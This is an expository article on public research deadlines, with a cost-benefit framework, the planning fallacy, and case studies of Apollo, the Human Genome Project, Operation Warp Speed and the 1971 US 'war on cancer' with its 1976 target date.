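# Public deadlines in research missions and the cost of missing them

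## What a public research deadline is and what is expected of it

A public research deadline is a publicly stated date by which a research effort is meant to reach a specific result. Governments, research institutes, patient groups and companies set them. Examples include conquering cancer by 1976, developing an HIV vaccine by 2007 and finding an effective treatment for Alzheimer's disease by 2025. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave itself four years to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent.

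Public research deadlines usually belong to a research mission, a funded programme organized around one stated goal rather than the questions researchers choose. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, includes "a defined time frame" in its definition of mission-oriented innovation policy. The Living Library quotes the OECD's count of more than 260 missions worldwide since the late 2010s, though research is only one part of many of them.

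People who run and study research disagree about whether a public deadline helps. Supporters argue that it brings in money and gets separate groups working to the same plan. Critics answer that discoveries cannot be scheduled, and that missing a deadline damages trust that the people who set it, or the whole field, will need later.

### The parts of a deadline

Suppose a health minister announces that the national research institute will have a malaria vaccine in use by 2035, and parliament votes money for it. The minister is the promiser and 2035 is the date. A vaccine in use is the endpoint, the result that would count as meeting the deadline, and the vote supplies the resources. The announcement lacks a judge to decide whether the endpoint has been reached. "In use" might mean a licence, a pilot in one district or routine vaccination of every infant, and if the minister's own department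 picks the meaning in 2035, it will be tempted to pick one that matches what the institute has achieved.

In *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, the economist Mazzucato (2018) argues that nobody can determine whether a mission has succeeded or failed without a specific target and time frame. The target should be either binary, such as whether astronauts reached the Moon and came back safely, or a number measured against a baseline. But the OECD's *Framing missions to set them on the right course* reports that under 40% of the missions it identified for reaching net-zero emissions had concrete, measurable targets. Some of the people running missions argue that it is better to start with an imperfect target, because agreeing on what counts as, say, a "net zero city" can take so long.

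That is a fair defence of a programme in its first year, but it also makes it easy for the promiser to redefine the endpoint after announcing the deadline. Redefinition is sometimes justified, and Mazzucato wants funders to be able to redefine a mission when early results show that they framed it badly. But when the promiser does this shortly before the date, outsiders can hardly tell whether the aim is to correct a mistake or to avoid missing the deadline. They can't rely on ordinary programme evaluation either, which Larrue, Tõnurist and Jonason (2024), in *Monitoring and evaluation of mission-oriented innovation policies*, consider ill-suited to missions because a mission's boundaries are unclear and keep shifting.

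A forecast differs from a deadline even when both name the same year. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information, and goals as what people would like to happen. It adds that people too often set goals with no plan for reaching them. A forecaster who wrongly predicts 2035 has made an error, but a minister who promises 2035 has used that date to ask other people for money and patience, and owes them an explanation if it is missed.

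Managers use internal milestones as checkpoints for steering. Mazzucato recommends paying out funds in tranches, each only after a project reaches its next milestone, and she wants funders to be able to end a mission if the indicators consistently show that its objective is out of reach. When a project misses a milestone, its managers learn from the miss and the project may lose its next tranche, but the public promise is not broken.

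A prize commits its sponsor to pay whoever reaches the endpoint by the closing date. If nobody does, the sponsor keeps the money and has broken no promise.

### What a date can bring

The main benefit claimed for deadlines is mobilization, meaning the extra money, people, institutions and coordination that a deadline brings about. It is hard to tell how much is extra, since money that would have come anyway does not count.

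Without a deadline, legislators have little reason to fund more medical research this year rather than next. The OECD's checklist for officials considering a mission includes whether they can commit to a time frame "to ensure urgency". Mazzucato adds that private firms invest when they see future growth, and that a clear public goal shows them where to look for it. Both arguments are plausible, but neither report separates the effect of the deadline from that of the goal and its budget.

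A public deadline helps laboratories, manufacturers and regulators coordinate, because they can all plan around the same year even though they cannot give one another orders. Kennedy's pledge to put a man on the Moon before the end of the 1960s is the standard example, because work on materials, food, medicine and electronics all had to be ready together. A deadline also forces managers to choose between lines of research. Almost any line might eventually help cure a disease, so a manager without a deadline has no strong reason to stop one.

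A date may also work as a commitment device, a promise that people bind themselves to keep by attaching a penalty to breaking it. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. The contract works if, when she wants to slow down, the benefit of running plus the $1,000 she would save outweighs the effort of carrying on. If the penalty is too small, she walks anyway and loses the money, which probably leaves her worse off than with no contract.

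Bryan and colleagues use the term "commitment device" more narrowly, for an arrangement that is not a way of influencing other people and that guards against the person's own wavering. A public research deadline only partly fits this definition. Its audience includes legislators, donors and rival laboratories, and much of the danger to the plan lies in the biology or the mathematics, which no penalty can change. The promise can bind only what the promiser controls, such as whether a government keeps funding the work or an institute keeps its people on the problem after the first disappointing results.

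### Why research may not keep to the date

Rachel can finish her run if she tries hard enough, but researchers may try as hard as possible and still not get the result. Craig Thompson, president of the New York cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, makes this objection in *Mission Possible?*, the centre's look back at the US cancer programme of 1971. He calls the Moon landing mainly a feat of engineering, for which NASA already had the physics, whereas nobody understands all of the basic science of cancer well enough to engineer a solution. The centre is sympathetic to the programme. People close to it helped to get the 1971 law passed, and it thinks the money paid off over the following decades. Thompson's objection doesn't apply to every deadline, because a schedule can be meaningful when researchers already have the principles and only need to build and test.

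Even then, the schedule will probably be too short. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own project will take, even when similar projects ran late. They called scientists and writers notorious for it. They said planners take an "internal approach", looking at the steps of their project and asking what might go wrong with each. Each mishap looks unlikely, and people are bad at combining the chances intuitively. If a project has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of running on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Adding some slack rarely fixes the estimate, because the new figure stays too close to the original.

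Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to take an "external approach" and ask how long similar projects usually last. This can be hard for research, and they give the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a prediction with little or no record of similar cases. As a partial solution, they suggest comparing overruns instead of totals, since very different projects overrun for much the same reasons. This should also work for research dates, because anyone can look up how far past their announced dates earlier efforts ran.

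Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, distinguish the planning fallacy, which is an honest mistake, from the deliberately optimistic estimates that backers of large public projects may give to win political approval. Public research deadlines invite both, since a promiser who needs a legislature's money has a strong reason to name a year within the legislators' own careers. It's not obvious that punishing lateness would help. Kahneman and Tversky note that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, although Brunnermeier et al. (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, read the experiments as showing that rewards for accurate prediction reduce the error.

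When the date passes without the result, the field or whoever made the promise may lose credibility, meaning trust, support or standing. Memorial Sloan Kettering says that the 1971 programme led the public to expect a cure just around the corner, and that this history helps explain why scientists hesitated over the Cancer Moonshot, a new federal initiative, in 2016. This is thin evidence, because hesitation is not the same as lost funding, and the centre itself says the scientists were grateful for the money.

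The remaining worry is distortion, where researchers change what they study, or how carefully they study it, to suit the date and not the problem. With a five-year deadline, a trial of an existing compound looks better than a study of how the disease begins, even if the study would teach more. Critics in 1971 feared this kind of premature applied work, and also feared that it would drain money from other fields. Benno Schmidt, the banker who chaired the Senate's advisory panel, replied that the panel had wanted basic research all along, and Mazzucato likewise denies that missions have to favour applied work. Distortion can also affect the choice of endpoint. The OECD warns that a target set too low attracts opportunists and adds little to what ordinary policy would have achieved, while one set too high produces an "empty shell" because the groups that matter most stay away.

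Mazzucato also replies to critics that a mission may miss its objective and still count as a partial success if it produces useful things along the way. That is true, but it does little to justify a deadline, because nearly every large programme produces something useful. The argument would also have to show that the deadline added to those useful results.

### Weighing the two sides

A public deadline binds the people who set it only if missing it has consequences. If a minister can miss a 2035 deadline without consequence, the date won't protect a research institute from next year's budget cut, and funders who notice this will discount the next date they hear. Serious consequences solve that problem, but they also make each miss more damaging and give whoever sets the deadline more reason to choose an easy endpoint, or to redefine a hard one when time runs short.

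A simple rule puts the quantities side by side. A deadline pays if

M − D > (1 − p) × C

where M is the value of the mobilization, D the harm from distortion, p the chance of meeting the date and C the credibility cost of a miss, all in the same unit. M and D arise whether or not the result comes in time. C arises only after a miss, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected size is (1 − p) × C. The rule is a bookkeeping device for comparing cases, not a finding from the literature, and nobody can measure the four quantities with any precision.

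This example applies the rule to an institute that could promise a treatment in either five years or twelve. All the numbers are invented, and M, D and C are in millions of dollars' worth of useful research.

| | Five years | Twelve years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobilization, M | 100 | 85 |
| Distortion, D | 30 | 20 |
| Chance of meeting the date, p | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Credibility cost of a miss, C | 200 | 200 |
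| M − D | 70 | 65 |
| (1 − p) × C | 120 | 60 |

The five-year promise raises more money but still loses overall, 70 against 120. It would come out ahead only if the chance of success were above 65%. The twelve-year promise excites people less but comes out slightly ahead.

In reality the four quantities move together. Mobilization depends partly on C, since a promise that can be broken without consequence attracts less support, and the money it attracts should raise p. The rule also leaves out any credit the promiser earns by meeting the date, which could be added to the left side, multiplied by p. Its most serious simplification is that it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A minister who will be out of office by 2035 benefits from the mobilization now and leaves the loss of credibility to the institute, so the deadline is worth setting for that minister at almost any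 p.

### Death rates as endpoints

The goal of several cancer deadlines is a lower death rate. Cancer is mostly a disease of older people, so in an ageing country the raw number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people can rise even while the risk at every age falls. The age-adjusted death rate removes this effect by using a fixed age structure, which makes years comparable. Statisticians calculate it by multiplying the number of deaths per 100,000 people in each age group by that group's share of a standard population, then adding up the results.

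SEER, the cancer registry programme of the US National Cancer Institute, works through an example with 19 age groups. It counts cases, but the arithmetic for deaths is the same. People aged 50 to 54 had 236.1 cases per 100,000, and that age group makes up 6.27% of the standard population (the United States in 2000), so it contributes 236.1 × 0.0627, or 14.8. The contributions of all 19 groups add up to 130.9. Dividing the example's 68,425 cases by its 48.7 million people gives about 140 per 100,000, because those people were older on average than the standard population.

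Anyone judging an old promise has to calculate the starting and final rates using the same standard population. Some earlier SEER publications used the 1970 population, and SEER warns against comparing those rates with rates adjusted to the 2000 population.

A promise to cut the rate by a share R in T years implies a steady yearly fall, r. After one year at that pace the rate is (1 − r) times its starting value, and after T years it is (1 − r)^T times that value. Setting this equal to 1 − R and solving for r gives

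r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T)

For a halving in 25 years, R is 0.5 and T is 25, so r is 1 − 0.5^(1/25), or 2.7% a year. The National Cancer Institute gives the same figure for halving the US cancer death rate by 2047, and reports that the current fall of 2.3% a year would produce a cut of only 44%. A fall of 2% a year, which is 50% divided by 25 years, would cut the rate by only about 40%, because each year's fall applies to an already smaller rate.

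The formula can also be used to check progress toward a target long before its date. If the rate falls by 2.3% a year for the first ten years, it must fall by about 3.0% a year over the remaining fifteen to meet the target. After twenty years at 2.3%, it must fall by about 4.5% a year over the last five.

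## Three dates that were largely met: the Moon, the human genome and the Covid-19 vaccines

People who want a date for curing a disease often point to the Moon landing, and sometimes to the Human Genome Project or the Covid-19 vaccines. All three efforts largely met their dates. People remember them because they worked, so they are a biased sample and can't show how often deadlines succeed. We can still learn from them how much the people who set each date knew at the time, and how the date changed the work.

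### Apollo

On 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely "before this decade is out". Anyone could check whether the goal had been met. NASA and Congress both took the deadline to be the end of 1969, although "this decade" could strictly be read as running to the end of 1970.

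Kennedy chose a lunar landing partly because his advisers persuaded him that the United States had a strong chance of achieving it before the Soviet Union, according to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*. The landing required no new physics, but the United States had made only one short suborbital human spaceflight by then, and NASA had no rocket big enough. NASA hadn't settled on the fuel either, so Kennedy proposed developing both liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters until it was clear which was better.

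Kennedy asked Congress for $531 million for the first year and estimated that another $7 billion to $9 billion would be needed over the next five. He said that it would be better not to go at all than to go halfway. He also raised the worry about distortion himself, warning that the work might pull scientists and engineers away from other important activities that were already short of them. Congress funded the program, and NASA's share of federal spending peaked at a little over 4% in 1966, when the agency put the total cost of Apollo at $22.7 billion.

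Even so, the people running Apollo were not confident of meeting the deadline. After the head of NASA's human spaceflight office resigned in 1963, his successor, George Mueller, had the programme analysed. According to Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*, the analysis found that the chance of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade was about one in ten.

### Schedule pressure and the Apollo 1 fire

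On 27 January 1967, a few weeks before the first crewed Apollo flight was due, fire broke out in the command module during a rehearsal on the launch pad. It killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Investigators thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at above normal air pressure, and flammable material spread the fire within seconds. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut.

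The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, in *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), criticized the workmanship on the spacecraft, in which technicians later found a stray wrench socket. But it attributed the accident mainly to overconfidence. NASA had tested and flown its earlier spacecraft in pure oxygen for years without a similar disaster, and hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, failed to recognize the test as hazardous. The committee did not name the schedule as a cause.

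Some of the evidence it printed does point to the schedule. James Webb, NASA's administrator, testified that the redesigned capsule included improvements NASA had known about before the fire "but which we could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He cited the removal of flammable material as an example of the redesign, but did not make clear whether that change had been left out earlier because of the schedule.

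North American Aviation, the contractor that built the command module, was also under pressure. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, led a review of the company. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a history of the launch site, quotes from his team's report.

The team had "little confidence that NAA will meet its schedule and performance commitments". The company's missed deadlines had already forced NASA to reschedule the whole programme. NASA witnesses denied any link between these problems and the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy noted that the spacecraft had been on the production line during the review, but they did not claim that the problems had caused the fire. The schedule probably made the fire somewhat more likely by discouraging late changes, but it doesn't explain why so many people missed the danger of the oxygen.

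The NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that critics asked whether the end-of-decade goal was pushing Apollo out of control, and that Webb and Mueller defended it. The Senate committee agreed with them, calling the date essential to efficient management and arguing that without a schedule the programme would take more and more time and money. But it wanted safety to come first, even if the date slipped. Brooke and Percy were more willing to accept a delay, writing that landing in the next decade would be no disaster and that the goal was "more incentive than directive".

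NASA let its intermediate dates slip. It postponed the first crewed flight by about a year and a half, developed a quick-opening hatch, restricted flammable material and set up a flight safety office independent of the programme. Its total cost estimate rose by $472 million, largely because of the longer launch schedule. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline.

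NASA still lost some credibility over the episode, mainly because it had kept the Phillips review from Congress. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review a month after the fire, NASA officials told him they knew of no such report. He later wrote that this evasiveness could only reduce confidence. A public deadline gives managers a reason to keep quiet about delays, and in this case the silence hurt NASA's standing with Congress more than the delays did.

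Nobody can separate the effect of Apollo's deadline from that of its funding, since Kennedy asked for both in one speech. The deadline would have had little effect without the money. The committee's claim that the deadline also kept the budget under control is plausible, because a programme with so many employees costs more each month it runs.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA. The two US agencies in charge, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, expected in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990) to need about $200 million a year for about 15 years. Congress was told that the project would cost about $3 billion in total and be finished by the end of 2005.

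The agencies set detailed goals only for the first five years and planned to review them annually. One goal was a map with a recognizable landmark about every 100,000 DNA letters along each chromosome. Another was to cut the cost of sequencing (reading) DNA to 50 cents a letter. Outsiders could check progress on both goals long before the 2005 deadline.

Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the Human Genome Project in 1988, recalled in 2003 that the members hadn't been sure that 99.9% accuracy was possible, or that anyone could produce unbroken sequence over millions of letters. But researchers could already read short stretches of DNA, and every stretch counted toward the total. They mainly had to make a known process cheaper, faster and more accurate.

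By October 1998, more than halfway to the deadline, the Human Genome Project had finished only about 6% of the sequence. That figure greatly understated its progress, because the early years had gone mostly into maps and better methods. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998), a news article in *Genome Research*, described the project as already two years ahead of schedule.

A competitor also appeared in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the whole genome in three years. In *The Common Thread*, his memoir of leading the main British sequencing centre, Sulston (2002) describes the heads of the public project as in "various stages of shock, anger and despair". In public they were calmer and insisted that Celera would produce at best a rough draft full of holes, as Smaglik reported in *Human Genome Project Deadline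 Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*.

That September the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. Francis Collins, who led the US effort, conceded in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that the private plans had had a "crystallizing effect", but said his side would keep to the new date even if Celera dropped out. The project then moved its date for a working draft from December 2001 to spring 2000, according to The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*. By Sulston's account, Venter replied that the new timetable had "nothing to do with reality".

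On 26 June 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, announced a first draft of the human genome. *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* calls the outcome a tie that the Clinton administration had helped to arrange. The public draft covered 90% of the part of the genome that contains genes, with about 150,000 gaps.

The race could easily have lowered the quality of the final result. In 1998 some of the project's advisers worried that people with narrower aims would accept the draft as a substitute for the finished sequence. Others pointed out that "finished" had no detailed definition, so the project could just declare the sequence finished in 2003. The planners kept the requirement of no more than one error in 10,000 letters. They also stated that "complete" would cover only DNA that existing technology could reliably copy and read, and they expected to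 leave out the centromeres (the pinched regions of chromosomes) and other highly repetitive stretches.

In NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the National Human Genome Research Institute, which Collins directed, announced that the project had met all its goals. It had finished more than two years early and spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* sets the targets beside the results:

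| Goal | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers (1994) |
| Physical map | 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks (1998) |
| Sequencing capacity | 500 million letters a year at under 25 cents each | Over 1.4 billion a year at under 9 cents each (2002) |
| Single-letter differences between people | 100,000 mapped | 3.7 million mapped (2003) |
| Gene-containing DNA finished to 99.99% accuracy | 95% | 99% (2003) |

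The table makes the 1990 planners look a little more accurate than they were, because the agencies set some of these targets only in 1998, when they knew much more about what was achievable.

The project left out about 8% of the whole genome, mostly repetitive DNA. Another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, published the missing parts in 2022, except for the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023. It seems too harsh to say that the project missed its 2005 deadline by 17 years, though it did on a literal reading of "the human genome". The missing regions appeared to contain very few genes, and the planners announced the exception five years before they claimed success, so outsiders could see and dispute the redefinition at the time.

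The original date seems to have put little pressure on the project, which was ahead of it before Celera existed. Steady funding paid for the maps and cheaper methods, and competition probably explains most of the rush to produce a draft. Competition did less to get the sequence finished. Sulston, who was not neutral, thought Celera's published sequence was no better overall than the public one, even though the company had used the public data. According to the Southeast Missourian, Collins told reporters in 2003 that Celera had never refined its draft, which left the public project with the only essentially complete sequence.

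### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort by its health and defence departments to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The goal was to produce 300 million doses, with initial doses available by January 2021. The date applied only to the initial doses, and the government met it with a few weeks to spare. Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021) treats the goal as a promise of all 300 million doses by January, and by that standard the government missed it badly.

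Nobody knew in advance which vaccines would work. Some used mRNA, genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a piece of the virus, and no regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine. Kevin Gilligan, a former official at the federal agency for pandemic medicines, told Fortune (2021) that a year earlier companies had made mRNA only in small lots for trials. But the researchers could build on years of vaccine research, much of it at the National Institutes of Health.

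A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale manufacturing. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, describes how the programme changed this order. The programme backed six vaccines based on different technologies. Companies combined or overlapped trial phases, ran some animal studies alongside human trials and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials ended. In some cases the government carried the financial risk, so if a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have paid for doses nobody could use. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion.

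The companies still collected early safety and antibody data from a small group before starting large trials. In December 2020, after researchers had monitored participants for about two months, the Food and Drug Administration authorized two vaccines for emergency use. Each was about 95% effective. An emergency authorization is temporary and requires less evidence than a full licence, so the companies kept following the people in their trials. The first Americans outside the trials got their shots on 14 December, about eleven months after research began.

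Deliveries ran late. In November officials had expected about 40 million doses by the end of December, enough for 20 million people. By 30 December the programme had shipped about 12.4 million. A month later manufacturers had released 63.7 million. This was 21% of the 300 million and 32% of the 200 million that the two authorized companies were due to supply by the end of March. GAO found shortages of factories, materials and trained staff. Staff at one factory said they had waited four to twelve weeks for items that were typically available within a week before the pandemic. The government gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other orders and asked for 16 defence staff to help with quality control.

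For the Covid-19 vaccines, government money made early manufacturing worth the risk, which a date alone could not have done. The date is harder to credit, because the first trials had started by the end of March, before Operation Warp Speed existed, and a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day was reason enough to hurry. Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first to be authorized, turned down government money for development and took only an advance order for doses. The date probably helped most with coordination, since factories, suppliers and the army's logistics staff all needed to know when to be ready.

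### Is Apollo a fair model for curing a disease?

Craig Thompson objects that Apollo was engineering and cancer is not. His objection is strongest where progress depends on discoveries that nobody could have planned. He told Memorial Sloan Kettering that no one would have expected Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop to find the first cancer-causing genes in people's own cells within ten years of the 1971 law. If later treatments depended on such discoveries, nobody could have scheduled those treatments.

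The best reply is that a funder can often plan around ignorance by backing several approaches at once. Suppose there are n candidate vaccines, and each has a chance q of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If, for illustration, each vaccine's chance of success, q, is 30%, a single vaccine would be a poor basis for a public promise. With six, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. The government could set a sensible date without knowing which vaccine would succeed. Kennedy's proposal to develop two kinds of booster followed the same logic.

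This works only if the candidates don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose they share one biological idea, which has a chance s of being right, and that q is now each candidate's chance of working if the idea is right. The chance of at least one success becomes

s × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

If s, the chance that the shared idea is sound, is 20%, six candidates give about an 18% chance of success, and no number of candidates can give more than 20%. To raise that limit, the funder has to pay for research into the idea itself, and nobody can say when that will produce a better one. For Covid-19 vaccines, s was fairly high. Most infected people recovered and developed some immunity, so it was reasonable to think that a vaccine could produce immunity too. For a general cure for cancer in 1971, s was very low, if there was a single idea to test at all.

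Thompson is right about a cure, but his objection doesn't rule out every deadline for cancer. Deaths from cancer fall when fewer people smoke and when more patients get existing treatments. A target date for reducing deaths in these ways depends mostly on delivery, and planners can estimate at least part of the time needed from what they already know.

A deadline is not safe just because the work is called engineering. Six years before the Moon landing, Apollo's managers put their chances of meeting the deadline at one in ten. Operation Warp Speed's vaccines arrived on time, but making enough of them took longer than planned.

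## The conquest of cancer by 1976

Many Americans in the early 1970s believed that their country had set a deadline for curing cancer by 1976, the 200th anniversary of its independence. Private campaigners proposed the date in 1969, and Congress endorsed it in 1970. Some accounts credit it to President Nixon, who signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50*, for example, says he promised a cure by the bicentennial when he signed the law. Nixon made no such promise in his main statements about the law, and in several of them he warned against expecting quick results.

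### Who chose 1976

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist and the widow of an advertising executive, had campaigned for cancer research since the 1940s. In 1969 she and her allies formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer. On 9 December it ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". According to Rettig's history of the law, *Cancer Crusade* (1977), Luke Quinn, a retired air force colonel who lobbied for Lasker in Washington, wrote the text.

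The committee asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" It suggested that by then cancer could be as rare as smallpox, diphtheria and polio, which it described as "almost nonexistent". In the same advertisement, it reported that drugs in 1969 could cure only 4 of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in 17 others.

Quinn also took the date to Congress. In March 1970, at his request, Representative John Rooney introduced a resolution calling the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rooney was one of the most feared budget cutters in the House, so his support carried weight. The House adopted a slightly amended version unanimously in July, and the Senate did the same in August. Such a resolution states the opinion of Congress, but it isn't a law and provides no money.

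Senator Ralph Yarborough, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, also used the date. In March 1970, he told the Senate that he wanted a panel of experts to recommend how to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976. The resolution that set up the panel was vaguer and sought success "at the earliest possible time", according to the Cancer History Project's *report of the national panel of consultants on the conquest of cancer*. The goal also varied among promoters. Yarborough's would have left many cancers uncured, while the committee had imagined the disease almost disappearing.

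They seem to have chosen 1976 because the bicentennial was a good occasion, not because they had estimated how long the research would take. Yarborough remembered experts testifying years before that a billion dollars a year would bring an understanding of the cause and cure of cancer in a decade. Even by that estimate, a programme starting in 1970 would have taken until 1980 and needed about five times the money the government was then spending. Another House resolution, *H. Res. 1087* (1970), called for a national commitment to cure and control cancer "Within This Decade".

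Nixon supported the campaign against cancer but did not adopt the 1976 date. In his State of the Union address of January 1971 he asked for an extra $100 million and "a total national commitment". In May he sent Congress his own plan and cautioned, in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), that the country faced a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". The same day he told reporters that the effort would not fail for lack of money but that a cure might not come quickly, according to the transcript published by The American Presidency Project. When he signed the Act in December, he wrote in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* that the rate of progress "cannot be predicted with confidence". He told the guests at the ceremony that he did not want to "raise false hopes", according to the transcript in Memorial Sloan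 Kettering's *Nixon signing NCA*.

The National Cancer Act doesn't set a date for a cure either. Its stated purpose is "to advance the national effort against cancer", and it directs the National Cancer Institute (NCI) to build a network for applying research results only "in so far as feasible".

Still, Nixon encouraged high expectations. He compared the cancer effort to splitting the atom and landing on the Moon, two projects that had succeeded within a few years, and he kept using the word "cure". Later, even the National Cancer Institute confused the campaign's date with the law's. In its *Hope and Promise Are Becoming More Real!*, published thirty years after the Act, an interviewer tells the institute's deputy director, Alan Rabson, that the goal in 1971 was to cure cancer within five years, and Rabson doesn't correct this.

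### How the campaign worked

Lasker had usually won money for medical research through powerful friends, including Senator Lister Hill, Representative John Fogarty and President Johnson. By 1969 all three were gone from Washington, and she turned to public pressure. A 1968 book by the physician Solomon Garb, *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*, helped her decide what to ask for. Garb thought the space programme had succeeded partly because it had a clear goal and an independent agency that reported to the president. He wanted the same for cancer. He became a co-chairman of the Citizens Committee.

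The campaigners also placed advertisements in the home districts of important members of Congress. In an interview quoted in KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*, Lasker said the advertisements "absolutely shocked" the House, because voters began telephoning and sending telegrams. Yarborough complained that the government spent 89 cents per person a year on cancer research and $410 on defence, and that Americans spent nearly twice as much on chewing gum as the government did on cancer research. Lasker had made the chewing gum comparison on television in 1959.

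The campaign used the expert panel to turn this interest into a law. Lasker and Yarborough filled half the panel with doctors and scientists and half with lay people, including prominent Republican businessmen chosen to head off opposition from Nixon's administration. One was Elmer Bobst, a drug company executive and close friend of the president. The chairman, Benno Schmidt, spent much of 1970 talking to congressional leaders and Nixon's budget director so that the panel's report would not surprise them.

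Yarborough opened the panel's first meeting by saying that conquering cancer by 1976 would be a fitting tribute to the bicentennial, but Schmidt was convinced that the crucial questions were organizational. In December 1970 the panel recommended moving the NCI's work from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to a new, independent National Cancer Authority. A month later, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced a bill to do this.

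In April 1971 the advice columnist Ann Landers, a friend of Lasker's, urged her readers to contact their representatives. About a quarter of a million did, according to Retro Report's *The War on Cancer*. The campaigners could also point to medical progress. Doctors had begun to cure some children with leukemia by combining drugs, and James Holland, one of those doctors, described the results to members of Congress. Lasker reasoned that if medicine could cure childhood leukemia, it could cure other cancers too.

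Nixon's plan kept the programme inside NIH but made its director report directly to him. The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler told KFF Health News that Nixon took up the war on cancer to deprive possible rivals of an issue before the 1972 election. Kennedy was the most likely rival. Whatever Nixon's reasons, the competition between the two men made it hard for either party to oppose a larger programme. The Senate passed its bill by 79 to 1, the House passed another by 350 to 5, and the two chambers then agreed on a compromise.

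### What the Act gave the National Cancer Institute

The NCI stayed within NIH but gained unusual independence. The president would now appoint its director and receive the director's budget request uncut. This kind of request is now called a professional judgment budget. Previously, by one account, four or five layers of officials could each cut the request before it reached the president. The Act also created a three-member President's Cancer Panel, with Schmidt as its first chairman, and a 23-member National Cancer Advisory Board.

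In 1971 the United States had three comprehensive cancer centres, which combine research and teaching with a full range of treatment. The Act provided for many more, and by January 1975 there were 17. The NCI also regained a budget for cancer control, which means bringing known methods of prevention, screening and treatment into ordinary practice. A congressional committee's report, excerpted in the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, describes the members as "very disturbed" that identifiable funding for this work had stopped in 1970.

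The Act authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. An authorization is only a ceiling, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. The NCI's appropriations, to the nearest million dollars, were:

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Rise on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | $233 million | |
| 1972 | $379 million | 62% |
| 1973 | $492 million | 30% |
| 1974 | $551 million | 12% |
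| 1975 | $692 million | 25% |
| 1976 | $762 million | 10% |

If Congress had held the NCI at its 1971 level, the institute would have received about $1.2 billion over the next five fiscal years, the last of which ended four days before the bicentennial. It received about $2.9 billion. After adjusting for the roughly 40% rise in consumer prices between 1971 and 1976, the annual budget a little more than doubled. Congress had already approved Nixon's extra $100 million when he signed the Act, so much of the first big increase came before it.

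### What scientists objected to

Most biomedical scientists who spoke up opposed the bill, mainly because it would put cancer research in a separate agency. They thought that cancer researchers needed daily contact with people studying other diseases and basic biology. James Shannon, who had directed NIH until 1968, wanted NIH to distribute any new money and to spend it on basic research. In a passage quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, he deplored science policy made by "uncritical zealots" and by experts in advertising. The House sided with the scientists on keeping NIH together, and the final law reflected this.

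Some also doubted that anyone knew enough for a direct attack. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prizewinning geneticist who sat on the panel, supported the law. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of statements by people who had shaped or run the programme, he recalled warning against "glib promises" about how soon it would succeed. Such memories can be flattering, but he also quoted what he had written in 1971, that discoveries about DNA and viruses had so far given "only a few answers centrally connected with human cancer". Holland, the leukemia doctor, told Lasker that the country needed more basic science. By his account, she almost exploded and replied that it needed "medicine for the people".

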